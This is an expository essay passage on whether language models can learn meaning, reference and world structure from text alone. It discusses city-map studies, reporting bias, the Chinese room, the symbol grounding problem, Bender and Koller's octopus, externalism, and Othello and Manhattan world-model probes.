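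The counts can still mislead us if one town is famous. Suppose the three towns were equally far apart, but newspapers wrote about Birch four times as often as about either of the others. Birch would then appear with each of them, by chance, four times as often as they appeared with each other, and we would get 80, 80 and 20 again. To rule this out, we need to know how often the newspapers mention each town overall.

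We also can't tell from the counts which end of the road is which. They would be the same whether Alder were the western or the eastern end, so the ratio of probabilities is exactly 1. More counts of this kind won't help, but a single sentence might. If a reporter writes that she drove from Birch toward Alder with the setting sun in her eyes, we can infer that Alder is to the west.

### Fifty cities and forty thousand places

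Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried this with 50 large American cities and samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s. The samples held only three to five million words each, and even neighbors like Memphis and Nashville may never share a paragraph in so little text. The researchers therefore compared the company that the names keep, using a method called latent semantic analysis:

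1. Count how often each word occurs in each paragraph.
2. Compress this huge table until each word has just 300 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar numbers, even if they never occur together.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of cities is.
4. Arrange the 50 cities on a flat sheet so that similar cities are close together.

The arrangement correlated with the real map at 0.53 for The Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for The New York Times, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the maps were rough. Newspaper stories also often open with the name of a city and its state, which would make two cities in Tennessee look alike and might explain the correlations. But when the researchers counted how often the cities' names appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion words of text, they still got a correlation of 0.32.

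They also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the cities on a sheet of paper that was blank apart from two axes. The students' average map scored 0.56 by the same measure, hardly better than The Wall Street Journal's, although the students were clearly better on north–south and east–west position separately. How often each newspaper named a city tracked the city's population more closely than the students' estimates did, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.85, compared with 0.51 for the students.

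Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged that their method could not distinguish the map from its mirror image. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) adds that the method gives no objective way to tell which direction is latitude and which is longitude. By both accounts, text supplied the layout, but a person had to orient the map.

Researchers who study language models usually solve this problem with a probe, which learns from places with known coordinates which way is north. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) found that early models contained limited geographic information and that larger ones had more. Later models have much more. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked how much of it simple word statistics could supply. He used word vectors, fixed lists of numbers computed from the words each word tends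 to occur near. He averaged the vectors for the words in each place's name and trained a probe to predict coordinates for nearly 40,000 places around the world.

The word vectors accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variation in the coordinates, and the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B accounted for about 88 percent. Some of the clues are easy to interpret. The names of places farther east have vectors more like those of British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising," while the names of places farther west have vectors closer to those of "purdue" and "ucla." The spelling "organising" is evidence of longitude even though the person who writes it isn't describing longitude.

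However, most of what these methods recover is which country a place is in. Guessing the average position of places in the correct country would account for about 96 percent of the variation. Within a country, even Llama-2-7B's north–south ordering of places matched the true order only weakly, with a correlation of 0.35. And when Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every method did worse on that continent than guessing its average position. This fits the clues available in text. Places in one country share a language, a currency and a government, which writers mention, but few words distinguish a village from another 50 kilometers to the north.

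The language model was still much more precise than the simple statistics. Half of its predictions were within about 760 kilometers of the right spot. The best fixed vectors had a typical error of about 2,450 kilometers, even though they came from Wikipedia data that identified exactly which place each name referred to. This comparison does not show whether recovering a layout like this amounts to knowing what place names mean.

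### Have speakers' bodies already shaped the words?

Max Louwerse, one of the two researchers behind the city maps, thinks patterns in language reflect much more than geography, because people talk about the world as they perceive it and move through it. In a 2008 study he pointed out that English text tends to name the higher of two things first, as in "attic and basement." People are quicker to judge that these words are related when "attic" appears above "basement" on a screen. Psychologists had taken this as a sign that readers picture a house, but the usual order of the words in text predicts the quicker judgments too.

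Some cognitive scientists hold that the mind mainly manipulates abstract symbols, and others that understanding a word means partly reliving what it describes. Louwerse argues in *Symbol interdependency in symbolic and embodied cognition* that both camps tend to underestimate how much the statistical regularities of language contribute to understanding. On his view, a word's meaning depends partly on other words and partly on bodily experience. A reader can often understand enough from the links between words, because earlier speakers' experience created those links.

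The roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi has turned a similar idea into a mathematical hypothesis called collective predictive coding. Many neuroscientists think that a brain makes sense of the world by constantly predicting what it will sense next. Taniguchi proposes that a society does something like this jointly, and that its language is the shared result. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) applies the hypothesis to language models. It treats each sentence m as a random sample from a probability distribution q that depends on the experience of the whole society:

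m ∼ q(m | everyone's sensations and actions over time)

A language model receives only a vast number of sentences, without the sensations or actions behind them, and learns how probable each sentence is. The sentences depended on their writers' experience, so *Generative Emergent Communication* concludes that the model implicitly learns about the process that produced them, including the writers' bodies.

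The first step is plausible, and the adjective and city studies are small examples of it. But a sentence can depend on an experience without revealing what the experience was. The newspapers' counts depended on where Alder was, but nobody could tell from them whether it lay to the east or the west. The equation has the same weakness. If two different histories of sensation would have led people to write the same sentences with the same probabilities, a model cannot distinguish them, however well it learns those probabilities. The hypothesis gives a reason to look for traces of bodily experience in text, but researchers still have to check which traces are there for each sense and skill.

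### Green bananas

The equation also obscures the fact that people describe their experience unevenly. Writers mention the unusual and leave out the obvious, which researchers call reporting bias. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), the phrase "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe." Frequency in text is therefore an unreliable guide to frequency in the world.

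Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, measured the bias for color. They found that "green banana" is 332 percent more frequent in Google's collection of digitized books than "yellow banana," which makes it more than four times as common. They then asked people to rate the usual colors of 521 familiar objects and compared the ratings with the books. Writers put a color word in front of an object's name

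- 5.6 percent of the time if the object has one typical color, like a carrot,
- 9.7 percent if it has a few, like an apple,
- 20.3 percent if it can be almost any color, like a shirt.

Writers therefore mention a color less often when it is easier to guess. For objects with one typical color, the color word that appeared most often with the object in the books was correct only 44 percent of the time. The small language models of the time, such as GPT-2, did no better.

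Reporting bias makes simple counts of what people mention misleading, but the text may still contain evidence of what is typical. A writer who mentions that a banana is green probably does so because bananas usually aren't, and the word "still" in "the bananas were still green" suggests that they were expected to change color. People are more likely to write such sentences in a world where bananas are usually yellow. A learner that takes account of why people mention things could therefore infer that bananas are usually yellow, even from text that more often describes them as green.

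Larger text-only models do seem to overcome the bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models to complete sentences of the form "It is known that most bananas have the color." After seeing five examples, PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, chose the most typical color for 64.9 percent of the 521 objects, while counting words in books identified it for 36.3 percent. On objects with a single typical color, the largest version of GPT-3 reached 82.3 percent. Larger versions of PaLM gave answers that were closer to people's judgments and slightly further from the book counts.

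This result does not prove that the models worked out the color from what writers left unsaid. Liu and colleagues point out that a large model may remember a longer passage that states the usual color. It may also have learned that words like "most" go with typical colors. In the first case the model has relied on somebody's testimony, which is possible because even obvious facts are usually written down somewhere, such as in children's books.

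Reporting bias is harder to overcome when a question is about degrees of likelihood. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models consistently rated a teacher buying a laptop as more likely than a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent in rating a nanny tutoring a boy as more likely than a boy tutoring a nanny. The paper offers reporting bias as one explanation. People rarely write about impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, but they do write about unlikely ones because they are unlikely.

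The newest work on whether scale removes the bias concerns multimodal models trained on captioned images. A person at a stadium is more likely to caption a photograph "at the game today!" than to count the people in it and say where they are standing. Kamath and colleagues searched two billion captioned images from the web and estimated that only 0.1 percent of the captions described where things were relative to one another. Statements about what was not in the picture were equally rare.

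They then tested 32 versions of one kind of model, varying its size and the amount of training data. Bigger models and more data made no difference on questions about "left of" and "right of," or "before" and "after." Both helped with counting, but so slowly that matching people would have taken several orders of magnitude more computation. Translating captions from other languages didn't help, which suggests that speakers of those languages leave out the same things.

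Kamath and colleagues found that people included details they usually leave out more often when asked for them. They gave people 100 photographs to caption. Under standard instructions, 2 captions in 100 contained a negation and 2 mentioned before or after. When the instructions requested these details, the figures rose to 52 and 44. Asking only for longer captions produced more of what people already tended to mention.

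The study does not show that these abilities are out of reach for current systems, since OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored 97 percent or more on two of the four tests, and several other commercial models did nearly as well on at least one. Their developers don't disclose what data they used, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from deliberately collecting what people leave out. Still, the contrast with bananas makes sense, because text about bananas is full of indirect evidence of their color, from supermarket talk about ripeness to "banana yellow" paint. If hardly any captions say what is behind what, a model that learns from captions has little evidence for working out which arrangement of objects the word "behind" describes.

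### Asking experts or reading their records

Expert systems relied almost entirely on what experts told their builders. To build MYCIN, one of the best known, researchers at Stanford University questioned physicians about infections and produced several hundred rules. One rule was roughly that if bacteria in the blood had probably entered through the gut, and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, there was some reason to suspect the genus *Bacteroides*.

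This work, which researchers call knowledge elicitation, usually has two stages. First, an interviewer gets the expert to talk, for instance by asking them to think aloud while solving a problem. Then someone turns the transcript into rules or a decision tree. The process is slow, and it fails wherever experts can't explain what they do or are mistaken about it. The builders of expert systems called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

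The alternative is to look at what experts have done. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared the two approaches for diagnosing soybean diseases. They gave one program rules that a plant pathologist had helped formulate, and had another derive rules from about 300 cases with a known diagnosis. On new cases, the rules derived from records ranked the right disease first about 97 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for the expert's rules.

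Language models can be used for either approach. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built a program that asks a company's employees what the columns of a data table mean, and follows up when someone names a colleague who might know. In 864 simulations, it recovered all the relevant knowledge 94.9 percent of the time. But the employees were language models with facts to pass on, so the experiment tests whether a program can find out who knows something and leaves out the difficulty experts have in putting what they know into words.

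*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares interviewing experts with reading records of their replies. Other researchers had collected short online conversations in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics, along with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. They had also interviewed four expert tutors and distilled the interviews into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the tutoring conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process as a second guide. They then tested both guides on new mistakes.

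When GPT-4o wrote the replies, they scored 0.246 points higher for quality on a ten-point scale with the guide extracted from conversations than with the guide from interviews. The researchers also gave the guides to people who had never tutored mathematics. Without a guide, these novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. The interview guide narrowed the gap to 0.43 points. With the extracted guide, novices scored 0.517 points higher than with the interview guide, and the gap disappeared.

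The novices' replies improved mainly in warmth. Replies written with the extracted guide scored 0.818 points higher on a scale of how caring they were than replies written with the interview guide, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. Two of the extracted guide's eight steps are to acknowledge the student's effort and to end with encouragement. About 60 percent of the replies written with it began with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try." The interview guide also includes encouragement, but only as one of ten strategies from which the tutor has to choose.

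Experts can presumably put these things into words. General, public tutoring tips from two college websites led GPT-4o to write replies that scored about as well overall as those based on the extracted guide. The usefulness scores are better evidence of specialized knowledge, because the extracted guide beat the two sets of tips by 0.40 and 0.60 points. The model evidently learned something about teaching mathematics from the conversations, but the interviews may have captured much of it too, since the interview guide was not significantly less useful.

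GPT-4o also did the scoring. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, and their rankings had a correlation with the model's of 0.79 on warmth but only 0.54 on usefulness. A second model, from another company, reproduced the main results. A more serious worry is that the experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than those GPT-4o wrote with no guide. Either GPT-4o was already nearly as good as the experts at this task, or the scores miss much of what makes the experts good. In the second case, closing the gap on this scale would be weaker evidence that the model had matched the experts' skill.

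*Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring results at work. The study followed 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by text chat while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Its developers had trained the assistant on records of earlier chats, with information about which chats had gone well and which agents performed best. The assistant suggested replies that the agents could use, change or ignore.

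Agents with access to the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent, while the best and most experienced got slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents who used the assistant were as productive after two months as agents without it were after more than six.

We would expect this pattern if the assistant passed on habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from their own methods. The weaker agents also began to write more like the stronger ones in their chats, which is further evidence for this. Some of the gain may have come from other help, such as links to technical documents. But when the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, so they had apparently learned something from it.

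A model could learn from the tutors and the support agents without either group having to write down its methods. But both groups worked by typing, so the records contained nearly everything that a pupil or customer received from them. The support assistant also had information about which chats had succeeded, which might not have been clear from the words alone.

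## Can a system learn what words are about from text alone?

A model trained on text such as the support agents' chat logs learns which words go with "printer" without any contact with a printer. Researchers disagree about whether it could know what the word is about. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

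People on both sides often run three questions together:

- **Reference:** are the model's words about particular things, so that its "Paris" is about Paris?
- **Structure:** does the model represent how those things are related, such as that Paris is north of Marseille?
- **Action:** can the model do anything with the things themselves, such as find the printer in a room?

A system could learn how words relate to one another without learning what they refer to. Similarly, a tourist whose street map has lost all its names can still see how the streets connect, but may not know which city the map shows.

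### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

The philosopher John Searle wrote *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) in response to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, because its programmers had given it a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that the program literally understood the story.

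Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, based only on their shapes. He gets so good at this that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it has "only a syntax but no semantics" and doesn't understand Chinese either.

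One reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, including the rule book and the paper, even if the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a person's heart weighs less than a pound and the person weighs more.

Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle says the camera would only send the man more symbols, and he could move the arms without knowing it. If he is right, senses and a body would not help. His argument therefore applies to every computer program, not just those that learn from text.

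In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how symbols can mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who read them. If you had to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, every definition would lead you to more symbols you didn't know. Harnad thinks this would be hard but perhaps possible if you already spoke another language, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts using their own language and their knowledge of the world. He thinks nobody could learn a first language this way.

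Unlike Searle, Harnad thinks that giving a system senses could solve the problem. On his view, the system would learn to sort what its sensors pick up into categories, such as horses, and attach names to them. Once it had learned some words this way, it could learn many more from descriptions in text, as in zero-shot learning.

Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that the same problem arises for language models, which compute with lists of numbers. But a dictionary is a poor comparison for their training text. A dictionary contains definitions and few reports of what happened, so nobody could use one to work out the order of Alder, Birch and Cedar.

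The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) applied the worry to language models with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is brilliant at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and pretends to be B.

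The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to and cannot help.

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. Their argument runs as follows:

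1. Communicative intents are about something outside language.
2. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it.
3. A model trained only to predict text receives only form.
4. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn how form relates to anything outside language.
5. So such a model cannot learn meaning, and cannot understand.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, because the first two steps follow from how Bender and Koller use the words and the third describes the kind of model they have in mind. They support step 4 mainly with thought experiments. Besides the octopus, they imagine a model that has learned from English text and from photographs, but never from the two together. Someone shows it a picture and asks how many dogs are jumping. They admit that this test is "ridiculous," and say the reason is what the training data lacks.

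Step 4 can mean two things. It may mean that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut if it met one. This is hard to deny, since nothing ever connected the word to anything the octopus could see or touch. It may also mean that the octopus's messages must eventually give it away, which is a much bolder claim. Bender and Koller argue that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many messages and replies. But a learner that generalizes doesn't need to have met each case before. The models in the adjective study usually gave the correct order for pairs that had not yet appeared in their training text.

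The bear attack tests only the bolder claim. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 A's emergency as a prompt, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, and so do recent text-only models, because people have written a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had only overheard two castaways. A also doesn't need the octopus to recognize a stick, because she is holding the sticks and needs words she can act on.

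### What assertions reveal

Bender and Koller also consider a model that has read all the Java code on a public website but has never seen a program run. They concede that unit tests, short checks in which programmers write down what a piece of code should produce, could help it somewhat. If the model often sees "x = 3" followed by a check that x equals 3, it can begin to work out what "=" does. But they argue that someone would have to equip the model to recognize such tests, which would give it more than form.

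Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked what a perfect learner with unlimited text could learn from the assertions in it. They let the learner ask, any finite number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Ordinary text sometimes provides the answer. Someone who writes "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" asserts that two descriptions fit the same animal, and people mostly try to say true things.

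The learner has to give every expression a representation. It succeeds if a second program, which cannot ask questions, can use these representations to tell whether any two expressions have the same value in any context where both make sense.

This is always possible if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. The method is:

1. List all possible strings of characters, shortest first.
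2. Go down the list, asking whether each string has the same value as the expression.
3. Stop at the first one that does, and use its position in the list as the representation.

The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list. "2+2" and "1+3" both get the position of "4," so the second program can determine that they are equal. But the learner learns only which expressions match, and it could follow the same steps without knowing that the strings are about numbers.

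The negative result concerns languages in which an expression's value depends on its context. Suppose each program checks whether some number n is less than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. The learner must determine when the result of this check is the same as "true." It asks about n = 5, n = 80 and n = 1,000, and the answer is always yes. These answers fit an infinite M, but they also fit M = 1,001, for which the check fails from n = 1,001 onward. However many questions the learner asks before it stops, some finite M will fit all the answers. So no learner can succeed with every language of this kind.

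This result supports Bender and Koller less than it may seem to. Someone who watched the programs run for n = 5, 80 and 1,000 would face the same obstacle, so the problem is the general one of drawing a conclusion about unlimited cases from a limited number. The obstacle also disappears if n has a limit, such as a million, because the learner can then halve the range of possible values with each question and needs only about twenty questions. Merrill and colleagues point out this shortcut, and say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder than code.

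A follow-up study, *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), trained language models on artificial languages and found that they became substantially worse at capturing meaning when the same expression could have different values in different contexts. So context dependence makes meaning harder to learn in practice too, but the theorem doesn't show that it makes meaning impossible to learn from text.

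### Borrowed reference

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that words can refer to things their user has had no contact with. Suppose ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and your friend Luke sends you the same sentence after reading it in a very short article. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

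Luke's sentence is false because it is about Giuseppe Peano, an Italian mathematician. Luke had never heard of Peano before, and the only substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel. So Luke's beliefs and experiences cannot be what makes the name refer to Peano when he uses it. Mandelkern and Linzen say it refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

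This view, externalism, comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam observed that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still use both words successfully. If one of them points to an elm and says "this is a beech," the statement is false, so "beech" still refers to beeches when that person uses it.

If externalism is right, a model's lack of senses doesn't stop its words from referring. The text it learns from already has a history that leads back to Peano and to beeches, whether or not the model can trace it. Reference depends instead on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. As a suggestive case, they describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!"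 and to discuss Peano, most of us would say that he had joined our community. But Izzy has a human brain and wants to get out, so a skeptic can agree that he has joined and still deny that the model has.

Kripke added the condition that someone who hears a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, you are no longer referring to the emperor. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which applies externalism to AI, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that theories of reference made for people need adjusting for machines. They propose that a name used by a system can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received under that name in training, with no intention required.

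Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, keep the condition and argue that models cannot meet it. When a person says "A bat is stuck in the window," her intention decides whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. They argue that a model has no such intention, so nothing decides what its sentence means, and readers supply a meaning themselves. They also object to the causal proposal. A model has one list of numbers for the name "Muhammad," so if most of the training text containing that name traced back to a famous boxer, the name would refer to the boxer even when the model was telling another Muhammad his credit score.

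The objection misdescribes how models work. Later layers adjust the numbers that represent a name to fit the context, so "Muhammad" produces different activations in a credit report and in a boxing story, as "bat" does in its two senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that different activations are not different intentions. They argue that a model trained only to predict pieces of text could at most have beliefs about pieces of text. But the goal a system is trained on doesn't determine what it learns in order to meet that goal. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people have beliefs about many other things.

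Coelho Mollo and Millière use the same training to argue for a positive answer. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including a connection to the senses and a connection to the world that words refer to, and argue that only the connection to the world matters for this problem. On the theories they draw on, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and the system has kept the state for that reason. Training on people's ratings can produce such states. If raters prefer true answers about the Eiffel Tower, training strengthens whatever states carry information about the tower, and the raters' knowledge of the world connects those states to it.

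They conclude that some text-only models may have grounded states, and that a model also trained on images may lack them. They don't claim that grounded models understand anything. The argument depends on what the raters reward. If raters prefer answers that merely sound right, training will favor states that track what sounds right to them. The argument applies more clearly to models trained further on ratings than to those trained only to predict text.

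### Meaning without anything to point at

Luke's word refers to Peano even though he knows next to nothing about him, so there must be more to understanding a word than reference. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) say that Bender and Koller simply assume that reference is the key to meaning. The words "justice" and "wit" mean something, but nobody can point to justice or wit. The phrase "aphid-sized accordion" makes sense although no such accordion exists. A postage stamp doesn't have to look like the ones we know, since it could be made of glass or be too small to see, and intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp.

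On Piantadosi and Hill's view, something is a stamp roughly because people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on its relations to "pay," "letter" and "deliver." Philosophers call this a word's conceptual role, and text contains plenty of evidence about it. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of the role. They accept that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like, but think it still knows some of what "coconut" means.

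Their evidence is largely that models' similarity scores for words agree with people's judgments. Similarity is only part of a conceptual role. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. "Hot" and "cold", for example, appear in similar contexts, but people draw different conclusions from them.

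Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, ran a stricter test that roughly reverses Harnad's dictionary. They gave language models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. After 24 examples, Llama-3-70B gave exactly the right word about 89 percent of the time. They then used its activations to predict which of three pictured objects people had picked as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for older word vectors and 33 percent for guessing. So the text-only model had learned something about how people group objects they can see, but it was far from predicting every choice.

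In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers defends the possibility of a "pure thinker," a being that has never sensed anything but can still think, for instance about mathematics. If such a thinker is possible, a model's lack of senses does not by itself prove that it cannot think. This doesn't show that any model does think, and a being that can reason about prime numbers might still have no thoughts about physical objects such as coconuts.

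### Boards, places and streets

Researchers can partly test whether a model has learned more than which words follow which by looking for structure in its activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. They trained a small language model on lists of moves from millions of games. The model received only the names of squares, in order, without the rules or any picture of a board.

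The model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. The researchers then trained a probe to read the state of each square from the model's activations, and it was wrong about only 2 percent of squares. When they changed the activations so that the probe would read a disc as the other color, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. This result matters more than the probe's accuracy because it shows that the model was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

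In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler code. The model mainly records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white, and this is all the information needed to predict legal moves.

Models trained on ordinary text also contain information about places and dates. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2 models and recovered the coordinates of places around the world, as well as dates such as when historical figures died and when films came out. But Barenholtz later found that simple word statistics hold much of the same geographic information. And although the Othello model used its board, recovering coordinates with a probe doesn't show that a language model uses them to answer questions about travel.

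A model can also predict well from an inaccurate map. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed turns that were possible. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran over the top of others. The researchers also compared routes that ended at the same corner and were heading for the same destination. The same continuations should be possible after both routes, but the models often treated them differently.

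The faulty map caused failures when the researchers forced detours. With a detour at about one turn in a hundred, one model's share of successful trips fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. A model trained on random wandering coped much better than one trained on efficient routes, probably because it had seen more of the ways a driver can reach a corner. The researchers also tested Othello models and found that one trained on random games had a nearly coherent board, while one trained on championship games did not.

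So whether a model builds a coherent map depends on its training data, and a high score on ordinary predictions cannot establish that it has built one. These were small models trained on games and directions. A model trained on the web has seen far more varied text, which should help, but much of what people write also follows common patterns.

A different kind of evidence compares models that have learned from different sources. If a text model and an image model both end up with the structure of the world, their structures should resemble each other. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite the main finding, that larger vision and language models measure distances between items in increasingly similar ways. It comes from a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, and the measurement works like this:

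1. Take about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. Give the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model, and record each model's activations.
3. For each picture, find the ten others that the image model represents most similarly. Do the same for its caption in the language model.
4. Count how many of the ten are the same.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the image models. Huh and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. But the highest agreement was about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbors in ten, compared with the 0.01 expected by chance. They leave open how much of the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise and how much is real difference. Some of it must be real, since captions leave out most of what is in a photograph.

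The result bears on Bender and Koller's thought experiment about text and unlabeled photographs. If the two structures were similar enough, a system could in principle match "dog" to pictures of dogs without any labeled photographs, by finding the one pairing of words and pictures that makes the structures line up. An agreement of 0.16 does not show that this would work for whole vocabularies, but the question is now how closely the structures match.

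### A map of what?

Even a perfect match would leave a philosophical problem. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we learn from physics about the structure of the world outside our minds, but not about the nature of the things that have this structure. The mathematician Max Newman objected a year later that a claim about structure alone has almost no content.

Suppose three towns lie on a straight road. Birch is one mile from Alder and two miles from Cedar, and Alder and Cedar are three miles apart. A map with these distances fits the towns equally well with Alder at the left end or the right. It also fits three beads on a string, spaced one and two inches apart, and the years 1990, 1991 and 1993.

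Newman's point goes further, because the map can fit any three things at all, such as a spoon, the Moon and Napoleon:

1. Pair each point on the map with a different one of the three things.
2. Define a relation between the things by copying the map. Call the spoon and the Moon "one apart" because their points are one mile apart, and so on for the other pairs.
3. The things now have exactly the structure of the map, under the relation we just defined.

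The same method works for a map of any size. If we say only that some relation among some things has this structure, we are saying only that there are enough things. So having the right shape isn't enough to make a language model's internal map a map of towns.

The Othello model illustrates the milder, mirrored version. Rotating a legal game by 180 degrees gives another legal game, and random play is equally likely to produce either, so the model couldn't learn from the lists of moves which edge of the board is the top. It also couldn't learn whether the game used discs, squares or anything visible at all.

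Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar objection to the view that meaning is conceptual role. "A and B" is true when both parts are true, and false otherwise. An electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages, but its voltages don't mean anything. A table that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1 describes "and" if 1 stands for true and 0 for false, but the same table describes "or" if 1 stands for false and 0 for true.

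One response to Newman is to rule out invented relations. The philosopher David Lewis held that some relations are more natural than others and so better candidates for what our words mean. Distance is natural, but "one apart" as we defined it for the spoon and the Moon is not, so this response excludes them. It does not exclude the beads, since they really are at those distances.

The map's causal history can rule out the beads as what it represents. A photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like her sister, but it is a picture of the twin who stood in front of the camera. In the same way, the model's map is of Alder, Birch and Cedar because those towns led people to write what they wrote. This is the externalists' answer again, and it seems right for reference. But this causal link gives the model no new information, so its map can be of the right towns and still be mirrored,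 with Alder at the wrong end.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and word statistics as English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on its text would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. They take this to show that models are not sensitive to meaning. However, the community's world would need a structure very like ours, or its people would be unlikely to write the same things. Whatever "umbrella" meant there would have to be related to whatever "rain" meant, much as umbrellas are related to rain here. The example shows that a model's weights alone do not determine what its words refer to, which externalists already accept.

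The remaining remedy is to supply a few fixed points from outside the text. Someone who stands in Alder and knows which way is west can orient the whole map. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which language models needed only a few grounded examples to line up their structure with the real one. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that a community shares, where text contains the numbers and the relations among them, and the senses supply the contents. Patel and Pavlick's result suggests that a system that already has the relations may need only a few of the contents to work out where the rest belong.

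Such help would be useful to the octopus. If it belongs to the castaways' community, its word "coconut" may already refer to coconuts, and it could learn from enough conversation that they are round, hard and good to throw. It still couldn't pick one out of a pile of unfamiliar objects by looking, unless something connected "round" to what round things look like. If someone showed it a few objects and named them, it might then recognize a coconut from what it had overheard, but it would need more than recognition to load the coconut into a catapult and hit the bear.

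## How much do text-only models learn about how things look, sound and feel?

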